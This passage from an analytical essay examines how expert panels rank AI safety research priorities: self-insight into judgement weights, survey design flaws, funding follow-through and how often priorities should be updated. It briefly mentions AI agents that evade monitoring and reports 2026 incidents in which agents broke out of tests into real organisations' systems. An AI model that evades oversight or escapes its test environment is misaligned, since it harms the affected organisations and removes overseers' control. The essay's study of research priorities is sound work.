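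A mismatch can also come from the design of the test, because the weight of cost depends on how much cost varies between proposals. In the example, each extra million dollars lowers her rating by 2.5 points. If the proposals had cost $9 million or $10 million, cost would have changed her rating by at most 2.5 points instead of 20, and its share of the weight would have dropped from 33 to 6 per cent, although her attitude to money was the same. "How much does cost matter to you?" is therefore too vague, and the organiser should ask how much it matters whether a project costs $2 million or $10 million.

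The equation also assumes that she adds the features up, which not everyone does. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) studied two stockbrokers who rated the growth potential of stocks using 11 factors from financial reports. Both did a substantial amount of what he calls configural processing, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others. For example, a broker might care about a company's debts only when its earnings are falling. An organiser can detect such patterns by adding terms for combinations of features to the equation, but the expert then has to rate more cases. Even the simple equation has four unknowns, so eight ratings give only a weak check of how well it fits, and 20 or 30 would be better.

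The same test could check whether experts combine importance and tractability by multiplying them, as the survey of 105 research areas assumes. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two ratings to get each area's promise score, so raising importance from 2 to 4 adds 4 points if tractability is 2, but 8 points if it is 4. For the expert in the example, however, importance adds 30 points to her average rating whether tractability is high or low. Multiplying may still be the right way to compare projects, but then the ranking reflects the organisers' formula as well as the experts' views. O'Brien and colleagues did not ask respondents for an overall rating, which would have shown how they combine the two.

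### What stockbrokers and doctors know about their own weights

Much of the early evidence comes from clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality tests and stockbrokers judging stocks. Nisbett and Wilson summarise a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein, which found serious discrepancies between stated and recovered weights in every study that allowed a comparison, but also some correspondence in almost all of the studies. Nisbett and Wilson, who were looking for failures, call this correspondence nearly the only evidence they could find that people can accurately report what influences them. A later paper by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, applied the approach to investment decisions, but presented its experiment as an illustration of a method because the sample and cases were limited.

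Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even this partial accuracy comes from self-observation. Psychologists and brokers learn in training how much weight to give each factor, so they could recite those weights without knowing how they actually judge cases. A researcher could test this by asking experts for their weights before they see any cases, or by asking what weights their average colleague uses. If a safety researcher's description of her average colleague predicts her ratings as well as her description of herself does, her stated weights show that she knows her field's conventions, but not that she has special knowledge of her own thinking.

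Studies of British family doctors suggest that the weights people state may also come from what they paid attention to. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, Harries and colleagues (2000) recorded which information 30 doctors chose to look at while deciding on prescriptions. The doctors' ratings of what influenced them resembled the pattern of what they looked at, but not the weights that the researchers inferred from their decisions. The doctors may have known what they had paid attention to and assumed that it had influenced them.

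Members of an AI panel could easily make this mistake. A member who spends ten minutes on a proposal's budget and then ignores it may sincerely report that cost mattered a lot. If members read the proposals online and had to click to open each part, the organiser could record what they opened and compare attention, influence and stated weights in the same way.

In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) found that doctors tended to overrate the importance of certain pieces of information. She fitted a separate equation to each doctor's decisions about prescribing drugs and judgements of patients' risk of heart disease. She tested and rejected the explanations that doctors knew how much weight they gave each piece of information but couldn't state it, and that a simple weighted sum misdescribed how they thought. Her results supported the explanations that doctors report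 what they are conscious of considering, and that they report how they think they ought to decide.

The idea that people know their weights but can't express them is worth testing on any new group, because it suggests a different remedy. One way to test it is to see whether people can recognise their own weights. In their 2000 paper, Harries and colleagues gave 32 doctors sets of policies that described their own prescribing and that of other doctors, and asked them to find their own. On an AI panel, an organiser could show each member five sets of weights, one of them hers. Members who were guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. If members did much better than that but stated their weights badly, the organiser could show them their recovered weights and let them confirm or correct them. If they did no better than chance, asking them to approve the weights would achieve little.

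None of these studies tested AI experts, so a comparison of their stated and recovered weights is needed to find out how accurately they report their judgements. They could do better or worse than the people studied. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to describe their weights well when their profession has rules about what should count and they get regular feedback on whether they are following them, as university admissions officers do. AI safety has no agreed formula for choosing research projects, so its experts have less of this guidance to draw on when describing their weights. But they may have argued more about priorities than most doctors have about prescribing, which could have made them more aware of what they value.

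### Confidence and competence

Kahneman and Klein examined two rival approaches to expert intuition and concluded that subjective experience is not a reliable sign of accuracy. In their view, a judgement deserves trust if the environment is predictable enough to learn and the expert has had the chance to learn it. Ratings of AI research priorities meet these conditions poorly. A researcher who has spent years running one kind of experiment may have a good sense of whether the next one will work, but hardly anyone has seen the outcomes of enough $10 million safety programmes to learn what they achieve.

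An organiser can check members' confidence by comparing their predictions with outcomes once these are known. If a member is 90 per cent sure about each of 20 short-term predictions, about 18 should come true. The forecasting panels already collect scorable predictions, and a priority-setting panel could add a few on the same subjects as its ratings. For ratings that cannot be scored, it helps to let members express doubt without claiming to know how accurate they are. Saeri and colleagues did this by having experts spread 100 points over levels of harm. They describe the resulting probabilities as a summary of the experts' beliefs, not as real-world frequencies.

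The two largest AI panels relied on members to judge their own expertise, but the studies that Rowe and Wright cite suggest that such judgements are unreliable. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that one of the main findings of research on expertise is that superior performance in one field carries over very little to others. They add that expertise depends on immediate and accurate feedback.

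A panel member can be better qualified to answer one question about a problem than another. An engineer who studies deceptive models may be well placed to judge whether a detection method could work, but a former grant manager might know better how much a laboratory can achieve with $10 million in two years. A single box marked "I have expertise in this area" doesn't distinguish between these kinds of expertise. Asking members about their expertise on each question separately would help a little. Asking whether they have run such an experiment or managed such a budget would help more, because others could in principle check the answer.

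When organisers give self-declared experts more weight, bias is a bigger danger than lost precision. If half of a 20-person panel counts double, the average is as precise as that of 18 equally weighted people, since (10 × 2 + 10 × 1)²/(10 × 4 + 10 × 1) = 18. Even if the self-ratings are uninformative, the panel therefore loses only a tenth of its effective size. But Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts may have been especially worried about the risks in their own areas. Extra weight for specialists would then amplify that worry, whether or not the specialists were better judges.

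### Two inconsistencies in the 272-expert study

Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, treated as a single risk, ranked eighth when all 272 experts on the panel chose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth of 24 when members rated severity. This gap would be surprising if both questions measured the same judgement.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. Members may have picked risks outside their own expertise because those risks came easily to mind, or they may have cared about something that the severity scale didn't fully capture. The first is possible because everyone could choose any three risks, but only members who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity.

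This difference alone can produce the gap. Suppose 60 of the 272 members know about overreliance, and six of them put it among their top three, while 40 of the other 212 do. Overreliance then gets votes from 46 of the 272 members, or 17 per cent, but from only 10 per cent of the specialists. If everyone picks three of the 24 risks, the average risk gets votes from 12.5 per cent of members, so overreliance is above average for the whole panel and below average among the specialists. The panel's answers would seem contradictory even though every member answered both questions consistently.

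Under the second explanation, one person could give both answers. A member might expect overreliance to do moderate harm almost everywhere and so worry about it, while thinking a catastrophe unlikely. Saeri and colleagues also note, as a limitation of the whole study, that experts may find it easier to imagine how a security risk would reach the upper levels of the scale than how a gradual social change would. This difficulty seems likely to affect ratings of overreliance, since people's habits change slowly and no single event marks the damage.

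The published data may be enough to distinguish between these explanations. An analyst could count how many of the members who rated the severity of overreliance also put it in their top three. If few did, the gap comes mainly from who answered, whereas if many did, it comes from what the two questions measure.

Overlapping categories could also have affected the votes. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". A member worried mainly about biological weapons might use two of her three choices on that worry, while a colleague with the same worry uses one. Severity ratings avoid this problem because rating one risk doesn't stop a member from rating another.

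The other inconsistency concerns harm to AI systems, which the severity scale didn't cover. The instructions told members to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Comments showed that members found this hard, and several wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a view of how much the risk matters. When members rated who was responsible for the risk, some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans.

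Statistical methods cannot correct such answers afterwards. If half the raters answer one question and half answer another, the average rating doesn't measure the group's view on either. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to take the low ratings as evidence that experts think AI welfare is unimportant.

A member can also understand a question but have no accurate answer to choose. On the scale of financial losses, "severe" ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" began at $100 billion. Someone who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose between a level that was too low and one that was too high. If half of these members rounded up and half rounded down, the results would show them disagreeing about the severity of the risk when they actually agreed.

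### Better ways to ask

Think-aloud tests are a good way to find misread questions before a survey begins. Saeri and colleagues tested their severity scale on six experts in this way, and O'Brien and colleagues made their rating scales and descriptions clearer after going through the survey one-on-one with a small group. If a share *p* of experts would misread a question, the chance that at least one of *n* testers does so is

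1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Six testers have an 88 per cent chance of revealing a misreading that affects 30 per cent of experts, but only a 47 per cent chance if it affects 10 per cent. If time is short and only two testers talk through an item, the 88 per cent chance falls to 51 per cent. An organiser should therefore spend the testers' time on unusual items, such as AI welfare, rather than on items that resemble each other.

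Experts may also voice thoughts that they would leave out in writing. Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test in which people gave different answers in speech and in writing, apparently because they evaluated and censored their ideas as they wrote. Company staff may censor their writing more than most people. An interviewer from outside the industry could collect their spoken comments and remove identifying details.

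Another experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe suggests a way to test whether written reasons are complete. People learned to sort examples and wrote down the rule they were using. A week later, they and a group of newcomers sorted the examples using the written rules. Agreement was high throughout, but the two later sortings matched each other better than they matched the original, so the rules had left something out. On an AI panel, one member could read another's reasons for rating ten proposals, then predict her ratings of ten more. If the predictions were poor, her reasons would be an incomplete guide to what she values.

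Repeated items measure how consistent a person is. Suppose an expert rates the same proposals twice, a month apart, and her two sets of ratings correlate at 0.64. If the inconsistency is random, even a perfect description of her views could correlate at only √0.64 = 0.8 with either set. A researcher who found that her stated weights correlated at 0.7 with her ratings might blame poor self-insight, when most of the shortfall came from ordinary inconsistency. Researchers can't measure consistency from the later rounds of a Delphi study, because members have seen the panel's answers and sometimes their own earlier ones. They would have to repeat a few items within one round, or have a group answer twice without feedback.

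Paired choices remove the problem of what a rating of 4 means. An expert who has to choose between a test for deception and better protection for model weights can't strongly agree with both. Her choices can also reveal confusion, for example if she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Eight proposals make 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would on average produce such a circle in a quarter of the groups, or 14, so a panel member with only one or two circles is fairly consistent.

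Comparing projects in pairs has its own drawbacks. The 105 areas in O'Brien and colleagues' list would make 5,460 pairs, so each panel member could see only a small fraction. An expert's choice also shows which project she prefers, but not whether she would fund either. Panels should also vary the order in which members see the options, since position can affect choice, as it did for the shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right.

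Rating concrete proposals, as in the worked example, helps a panel of developers and safety researchers more. When members rate a broad area such as "detecting deception", the two groups may differ because they disagree about how tractable it is or because one cares more about tractability. If every proposal comes with figures for its importance, tractability and cost, and members accept them for the exercise, the only remaining differences are in how much members care about each factor. The organiser can then look for disagreements about the figures themselves by asking members to estimate them for real projects.

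Rating 30 proposals each would take members a long time, but comparing groups requires fewer ratings from each member. Suppose 40 developers and 40 safety researchers each rate the eight proposals in the example, and the effect of importance varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 12 points. The difference between the groups' average effects would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the comparison would probably detect a true difference of 6 points.

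The results would depend on the proposals. Realistic proposals contain details that influence readers in ways the organiser didn't plan. A panel that had seen only expensive projects might also weigh cost differently. Members may treat an imaginary grant less seriously than a real one.

The exercise could nonetheless reveal influences that people wouldn't admit to or might not notice. For example, half the proposals could require companies to give outside researchers access to unreleased models. If developers rated those proposals 15 points lower than otherwise identical ones, while safety researchers rated both kinds the same, the organiser would know that access mattered to the developers, whatever they wrote in the comments. The reason could be loyalty to their employers or a justified fear that someone would steal the models. Adding secure facilities to half the proposals that require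 access would help distinguish these reasons, because a developer whose main worry was theft should then object much less.

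## Whether agreed priorities change the research that gets done

A ranking of safety problems is useful only if it changes what researchers do. For that to happen, someone with money or staff has to read the list, accept it, be able to act on it, and then do something they wouldn't have done anyway. Suppose a field has 100 funders and laboratory heads, and 60 of them read a new list of priorities. Thirty of those accept it, and 15 of the 30 have the money and staff to start a project. If 10 of the 15 were already planning one, the list has changed five research programmes, although 15 appear to follow it.

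### From a list to a funded study

Medicine has more experience with agreed research priorities than AI does. The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation, brings patients, carers and health professionals together in partnerships that each agree on a "Top 10" of research priorities, usually for one condition. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people who between them knew 25 of these partnerships. Researchers tended to cite a priority to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. No interviewee reported a researcher changing plans to take up a priority or dropping a topic because it wasn't on the list.

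The lists still had some effect. Some researchers said they were more confident about persisting with grant applications when their topic was on a list. If a funder chooses one planned study over another because it addresses a priority, that also changes which research gets done, even if no researcher has changed their mind. Charities that fund research also used the lists to explain their choices to trustees and donors, though none of the charities interviewed had decided to fund only listed priorities.

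The evidence is thin, however. Only three interviewees were researchers who had worked with a list they had not helped to make. If a third of such researchers changed their plans, the chance that none of these three did would be (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many priorities had received funding.

The interviews are more informative about what goes wrong after publication. A priority is usually too broad to study directly, so somebody has to find out which parts remain unanswered, narrow it to one question and design a project. Misunderstandings can arise at each step. One partnership asked how parenting styles affect the treatment of young people with mental health problems, and funders thought it meant parents who were mentally ill. Another funder wrote a call for proposals without speaking to anyone from the partnership, and worded it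 so badly that nobody could write a proposal in response.

An AI funder could easily make the same mistake. If a panel rates "oversight of AI agents" highly, a funder might pay for a survey of existing monitoring tools when the members wanted tools that still work if an agent tries to evade them. The funder could ask a few members to read the draft call, which would take them about an hour.

Steering group members were also sometimes exhausted by the time they had agreed on a list, and their funding ended at the same point. The person who led partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection, found that a patient society supported the eczema priorities, but no organisation existed to promote the cellulitis ones. Working closely with outside funders after publication, for example on a joint funding call, helped more than inviting them to meetings, which did not by itself influence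 their decisions.

Even a well-funded call for research proposals can fail if too few people have the skills to respond, so some charities paid for preparatory work first. The MS Society, a British multiple sclerosis charity, helped research groups plan a clinical trial, which an American charity then funded. An AI funder might also have to pay for preparatory work in hardware security, which requires people who understand both chips and AI models.

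The patient organisation that led the Lyme disease partnership couldn't recruit a single clinical researcher to its steering group, and seven years later no British study had addressed the partnership's priorities. This is only one case, and the dispute over the origin and treatment of chronic Lyme disease may have prevented the research as well as the recruitment. But the case gives organisers of AI panels another reason to worry about the shortage of developers, who are best placed to carry out some of the priorities.

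### What follow-up studies can show about cause

The simplest follow-up is to count how many studies address the agreed priorities. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities* did this for kidney patients on or near dialysis. The top ten priorities accounted for 17.4 per cent of studies in the medical literature, 22.5 per cent of registered randomised trials and 21.4 per cent of the 70 studies that funding organisations supported. None of the 70 funded studies dealt with itching, access to transplants, the effects of dietary restrictions or the psychological and social effects of kidney failure.

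These figures show how well research matches patients' wishes, but not whether the list made any difference, because there is no count from before it existed. The slightly higher share among funded studies is also weak evidence of an effect. With 70 studies, a share of 21.4 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between that share and the one in the literature.

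A mismatch between agreed priorities and actual research can be just as hard to interpret. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, compared the treatments that James Lind Alliance partnerships wanted tested with those in registered trials, and concluded that there was an important mismatch. Their erratum dates the trials from 2003 to 2012. According to Staley and colleagues, the first partnership's results came out in 2010, so most of these trials could not have responded to any partnership's priorities. The comparison is good evidence that patients and clinicians needed a say in what gets studied, but it can't show that researchers ignored their priorities after they were published.

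The group with the best apparent record did the research on its own list. Paediatric Emergency Research UK and Ireland, a network of researchers, published priorities for children's emergency medicine in 2015 after a two-stage Delphi study of its members. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* states that studies at several hospitals have since addressed most of the initial priorities and helped to update national guidelines. The network avoided most of the problems that Staley and colleagues describe because the people who set the priorities could also run the studies. For the same reason, we can't tell how much the list changed the research they did. Members may have proposed questions that they wanted to study anyway, and the network acknowledges that their research agendas may have biased the first list.

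Conservation offers a longer follow-up across a whole field. In 2008, a workshop of scientists and practitioners drew up 100 questions whose answers would most help to protect the world's biodiversity. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, found that 229 papers had cited the list by July 2016. Only 70 (31 per cent) cited it to justify research on a particular question or theme. Another 104 cited it for a general remark about the importance of biodiversity, and 32 cited it in work to compile other lists. Even if the list had prompted the research in all 70 papers, a citation count would overstate its influence on research about threefold.

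Jucker and colleagues then asked 222 people to rate the questions for relevance, with each person scoring ten chosen at random. They measured research effort by counting review articles published since 2009. The two scores had a correlation of 0.29, so differences in relevance account for about 8 per cent of the differences in effort. The researchers identified 21 knowledge gaps, which are questions with above-average relevance and below-average effort. That number is close to what such a weak link would produce. If two scores are unrelated and we split each at its median, 25 of 100 questions will land in that corner by chance. With a correlation of 0.29, the expected number is

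100 × (1/4 − arcsin(0.29)/2π) ≈ 20.

The correlation also doesn't show that relevance attracts research. Respondents gave higher scores to topics they knew well, and people tend to know topics that are already being studied. Jucker and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Questions about new technology scored lowest on familiarity and low on relevance, even though conservationists had begun to use drones and genetic methods widely. Something similar may have happened in the survey of 105 AI research areas, where testing and monitoring ranked highest. Companies, non-profits and government institutes were already working on tests for dangerous abilities, so the experts may have found the value of such tests easier to picture.

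To isolate the effect of a list, a researcher needs a comparison with similar topics that aren't on it. The James Lind Alliance asks its partnerships to publish the 20 to 30 questions on their shortlist as well as the final ten, so the questions in eleventh and twelfth place could serve this purpose. The estimated effect is

(change in studies on listed topics) − (change in studies on topics that just missed the list).

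Suppose researchers publish 20 papers a year on the listed topics before the list and 50 a year afterwards, while papers on topics that narrowly missed the list rise from 20 to 45. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute 30 extra papers a year to the list. But the whole field was growing, and papers on the near misses rose by 25, so the list may account for only five. Even five could be too many if funders moved money from the near misses to the listed topics, because each paper that moved would count twice, once as a gain and once as a loss.

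### How to trace the influence of an AI panel

AI funding already overlaps with what the panels recommend, but the panels didn't necessarily influence it. Detecting hidden abilities ranked sixth in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. As an example of funding for this area, they cite a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, which planned to spend $40 million on 21 topics, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. The call closed in April 2025 and the survey results came out in May, so Open Philanthropy chose the topic before it could have read them.

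A joint agenda makes influence even harder to trace. *The Singapore Consensus* draws partly on AI companies' own research agendas, so a company that later works on a topic in the document may simply be following its own plan. Having its staff named on the document also doesn't commit the company to anything.

A funding call that cites a panel would be better evidence, but funders can add the citation after deciding what to fund, as researchers do in grant applications. Staley and colleagues describe charities that ask applicants to tick a box if their proposal addresses a priority. This makes it easier to count such proposals, but several interviewees worried that applicants would claim a favourite project fitted a broad priority. An organiser could learn more by asking funders to record their provisional choices before seeing the panel's results and their final choices afterwards.

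Organisers could also run an experiment to test whether featuring a research area attracts funding. The top scores in a survey are often too close to separate. If ten areas are practically tied, the organiser could choose five at random to feature in the summary and list the other five only in the full table. Readers would lose little, since the experts' ratings gave no good reason to prefer either group. If the featured areas then attracted more new money than the others, the publicity would be a likely cause. Ten areas could reveal only a large effect, so several panels would have to run the experiment and pool their results.

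### What holds companies back even when their staff agree

A company's research staff may rate a problem highly and still be unable to work on it, because other people set the budget and have to consider what rivals are doing. Engineers who build a test for deception can't spend the same months on the next product. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, because the people most exposed to the risks aren't the ones best placed to reduce them.

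Companies have stronger commercial reasons to pursue some priorities than others. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow came first in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, and a company planning to spend billions of dollars on a larger model has its own reasons to want such forecasts. One respondent worried that this research would also help people build more capable systems, which could cancel out the benefit to safety. Companies have less reason to look for hidden abilities. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may have an incentive to understate what its model can do to meet regulatory standards, though they add that companies including Anthropic have done some work in this area. A funder who wants to change what gets done should therefore ask which of the top-ranked areas companies would neglect without her funding.

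Confidentiality makes it harder for companies to work with others. A company may be reluctant to let outside researchers examine an unreleased model because doing so could expose trade secrets or make the model easier to steal. *The Singapore Consensus* treats this partly as a technical problem and calls for secure testing facilities that allow thorough evaluation while protecting intellectual property. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could offer tax incentives to companies that submit their models to independent tests.

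Secrecy also makes uptake harder to measure. A company may put ten people on a panel's top priority and publish nothing, so a count of papers, like the one for conservation, would miss their work. It may also publish one prominent paper on a problem that hardly anyone there still works on. Companies could correct both errors by reporting roughly how many staff they assign to each area, if necessary to an outside body that publishes only the total for all companies.

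Competition law limits what companies can agree to do. European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development or investment, and American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a method for testing models is probably less legally risky than agreeing to delay products until the models pass the test. Dividing up the research could also be risky if each company promised to stay out of the others' topics. European law exempts some agreements that promote technical progress and benefit consumers, but companies may hesitate to rely on an exemption they aren't sure applies.

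A panel can reduce this problem by leaving the decisions to each company. Members rate research problems, an independent organiser publishes the averages, and each company makes its own plans without promising anything to the others. For research that must be done jointly, a government institute or a charity could hold the money and commission the work. Neither arrangement removes every legal risk, so the organiser should get legal advice before inviting companies and keep product plans and release dates out of the questions.

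### Whether ratings predict which ideas succeed

A funder who acts on a list of priorities still has to hope that highly rated research will turn out to be more valuable than research with low ratings. Funders can rarely check this, because they never see how the projects they rejected would have gone.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, got round the problem by assigning ideas to researchers at random. They took 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from a language model. Six of the ideas concerned safety. Expert reviewers had already rated all of them in an earlier study. Each of 43 researchers then spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea, without knowing where it came from, and wrote a short paper on the results. A new set of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source, scored the finished projects. These are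 the average scores, out of 10:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the work began, reviewers rated the AI ideas 0.79 points higher overall. Afterwards they rated the human ideas 0.56 points higher, but with only 43 projects, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and that is much harder to attribute to chance. A funder who relied on the first ratings would have put most of her money into the AI ideas, probably without any benefit.

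The human ideas' average scores held steady, which could happen even if reviewers couldn't pick out the good ones. If two ideas score 3 and 7 beforehand and 7 and 3 afterwards, the average stays at 5 while the ranking reverses. Si and colleagues report that scores before and after the ideas were carried out were weakly correlated in most cases, and moderately negatively correlated for the excitement of AI ideas.

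The reviewers' comments suggest why. When they had only a proposal to read, they often assumed that the method would work, and one reviewer admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once they had results, nearly all the reviewers considered how well the method performed. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before. In six projects, the AI idea included an ambitious study with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving these projects out did not change the main result.

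Part of the weak correlation may come from disagreement between reviewers rather than bad predictions. If half the variation in each set of scores reflects real differences in quality and half is noise, even perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The second set of scores also measures only what reviewers thought of a four-page paper, not whether the work made any AI system safer.

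The results may not apply to panels that rate whole research areas. An area contains many projects, so good and bad luck will partly cancel out, and experts might predict its average result more accurately than the result of a single idea. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every prediction. If experts tend to assume that methods will work, they may overrate untested areas compared with those where researchers have already found the difficulties. That would be a serious problem for AI safety, where panels must often compare new approaches with old ones.

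Funders can protect themselves by paying for small trials before large programmes. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, so a trial with 103 hours of work cost about $2,660, plus roughly $210 for reviews. At a more realistic $100 an hour, the same work would cost $10,300. Fifty such trials would cost about half a million dollars, or 5 per cent of the $10 million that O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to imagine. Trials wouldn't suit work that needs large models or years of data, but they could help funders reject some weak ideas early. If funders recorded the panel's ratings before the trials, they would also learn how far to trust such ratings next time.

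### How quickly priorities go out of date

Expert ratings can become outdated before a funder reads them. O'Brien and colleagues stopped collecting ratings on 4 March 2025 and published them in May. By then, they write, new challenges had already emerged from reasoning models, which work through problems step by step and often do better with more computing time. The survey also asked what $10 million would achieve "over the next two years". For the last respondents, that period ends in March 2027, so most of a two-year programme starting in late 2026 would fall outside it.

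The 272-expert panel looked further ahead, to 2030, but its members gave their last ratings in November 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests. Whether these incidents should change the ratings depends on what each member had expected. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 30 per cent if agents escape their tests within a year and 15 per cent if they don't. If she had given an escape a 60 per cent chance, her overall estimate was 24 per cent and should now rise to 30. If she had given it a 95 per cent chance, her estimate was already above 29 per cent and should barely change. Only a new round of ratings would show how surprised the panel was.

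Organisers in the slower-moving fields above waited about ten years before revisiting their priorities, which would be far too long for AI. The Singapore agenda's organisers revised it after one year, and the forecasting panel LEAP surveys its members every month. Frequent surveys catch changes sooner but require more work from members. If 2 per cent of a panel leave each month, only 62 per cent of the original members will remain after two years. Their replacements may hold different views, so the organiser should measure change only among people who answered both of the surveys being compared.

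Many of the changes between monthly surveys will also be noise. If 30 people rate a problem twice and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average change has a standard error of 0.18 points, so a rise of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

Updating research priorities on a mixed schedule seems more sensible than updating them constantly or rarely. An organiser could have members re-rate the 20 leading problems every three months, let them propose new ones at any time, and revise the whole list once a year. A major incident or unexpected test result could trigger an extra round. Funders could then use the latest ratings for new grants without cancelling a three-year project because its topic fell from third place to eighth.

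Updates must also account for what the earlier list achieved. Suppose the first $10 million spent on a problem gets researchers 30 per cent of the way to a solution, and the next $10 million only another 10 per cent. If a funder responds to the panel by spending the first $10 million, the problem's tractability rating should fall in the next round, even though the members were right to rate it highly before. They can't make that adjustment unless they know about the grant, so the organiser should show them current spending on each problem before they rate it again.
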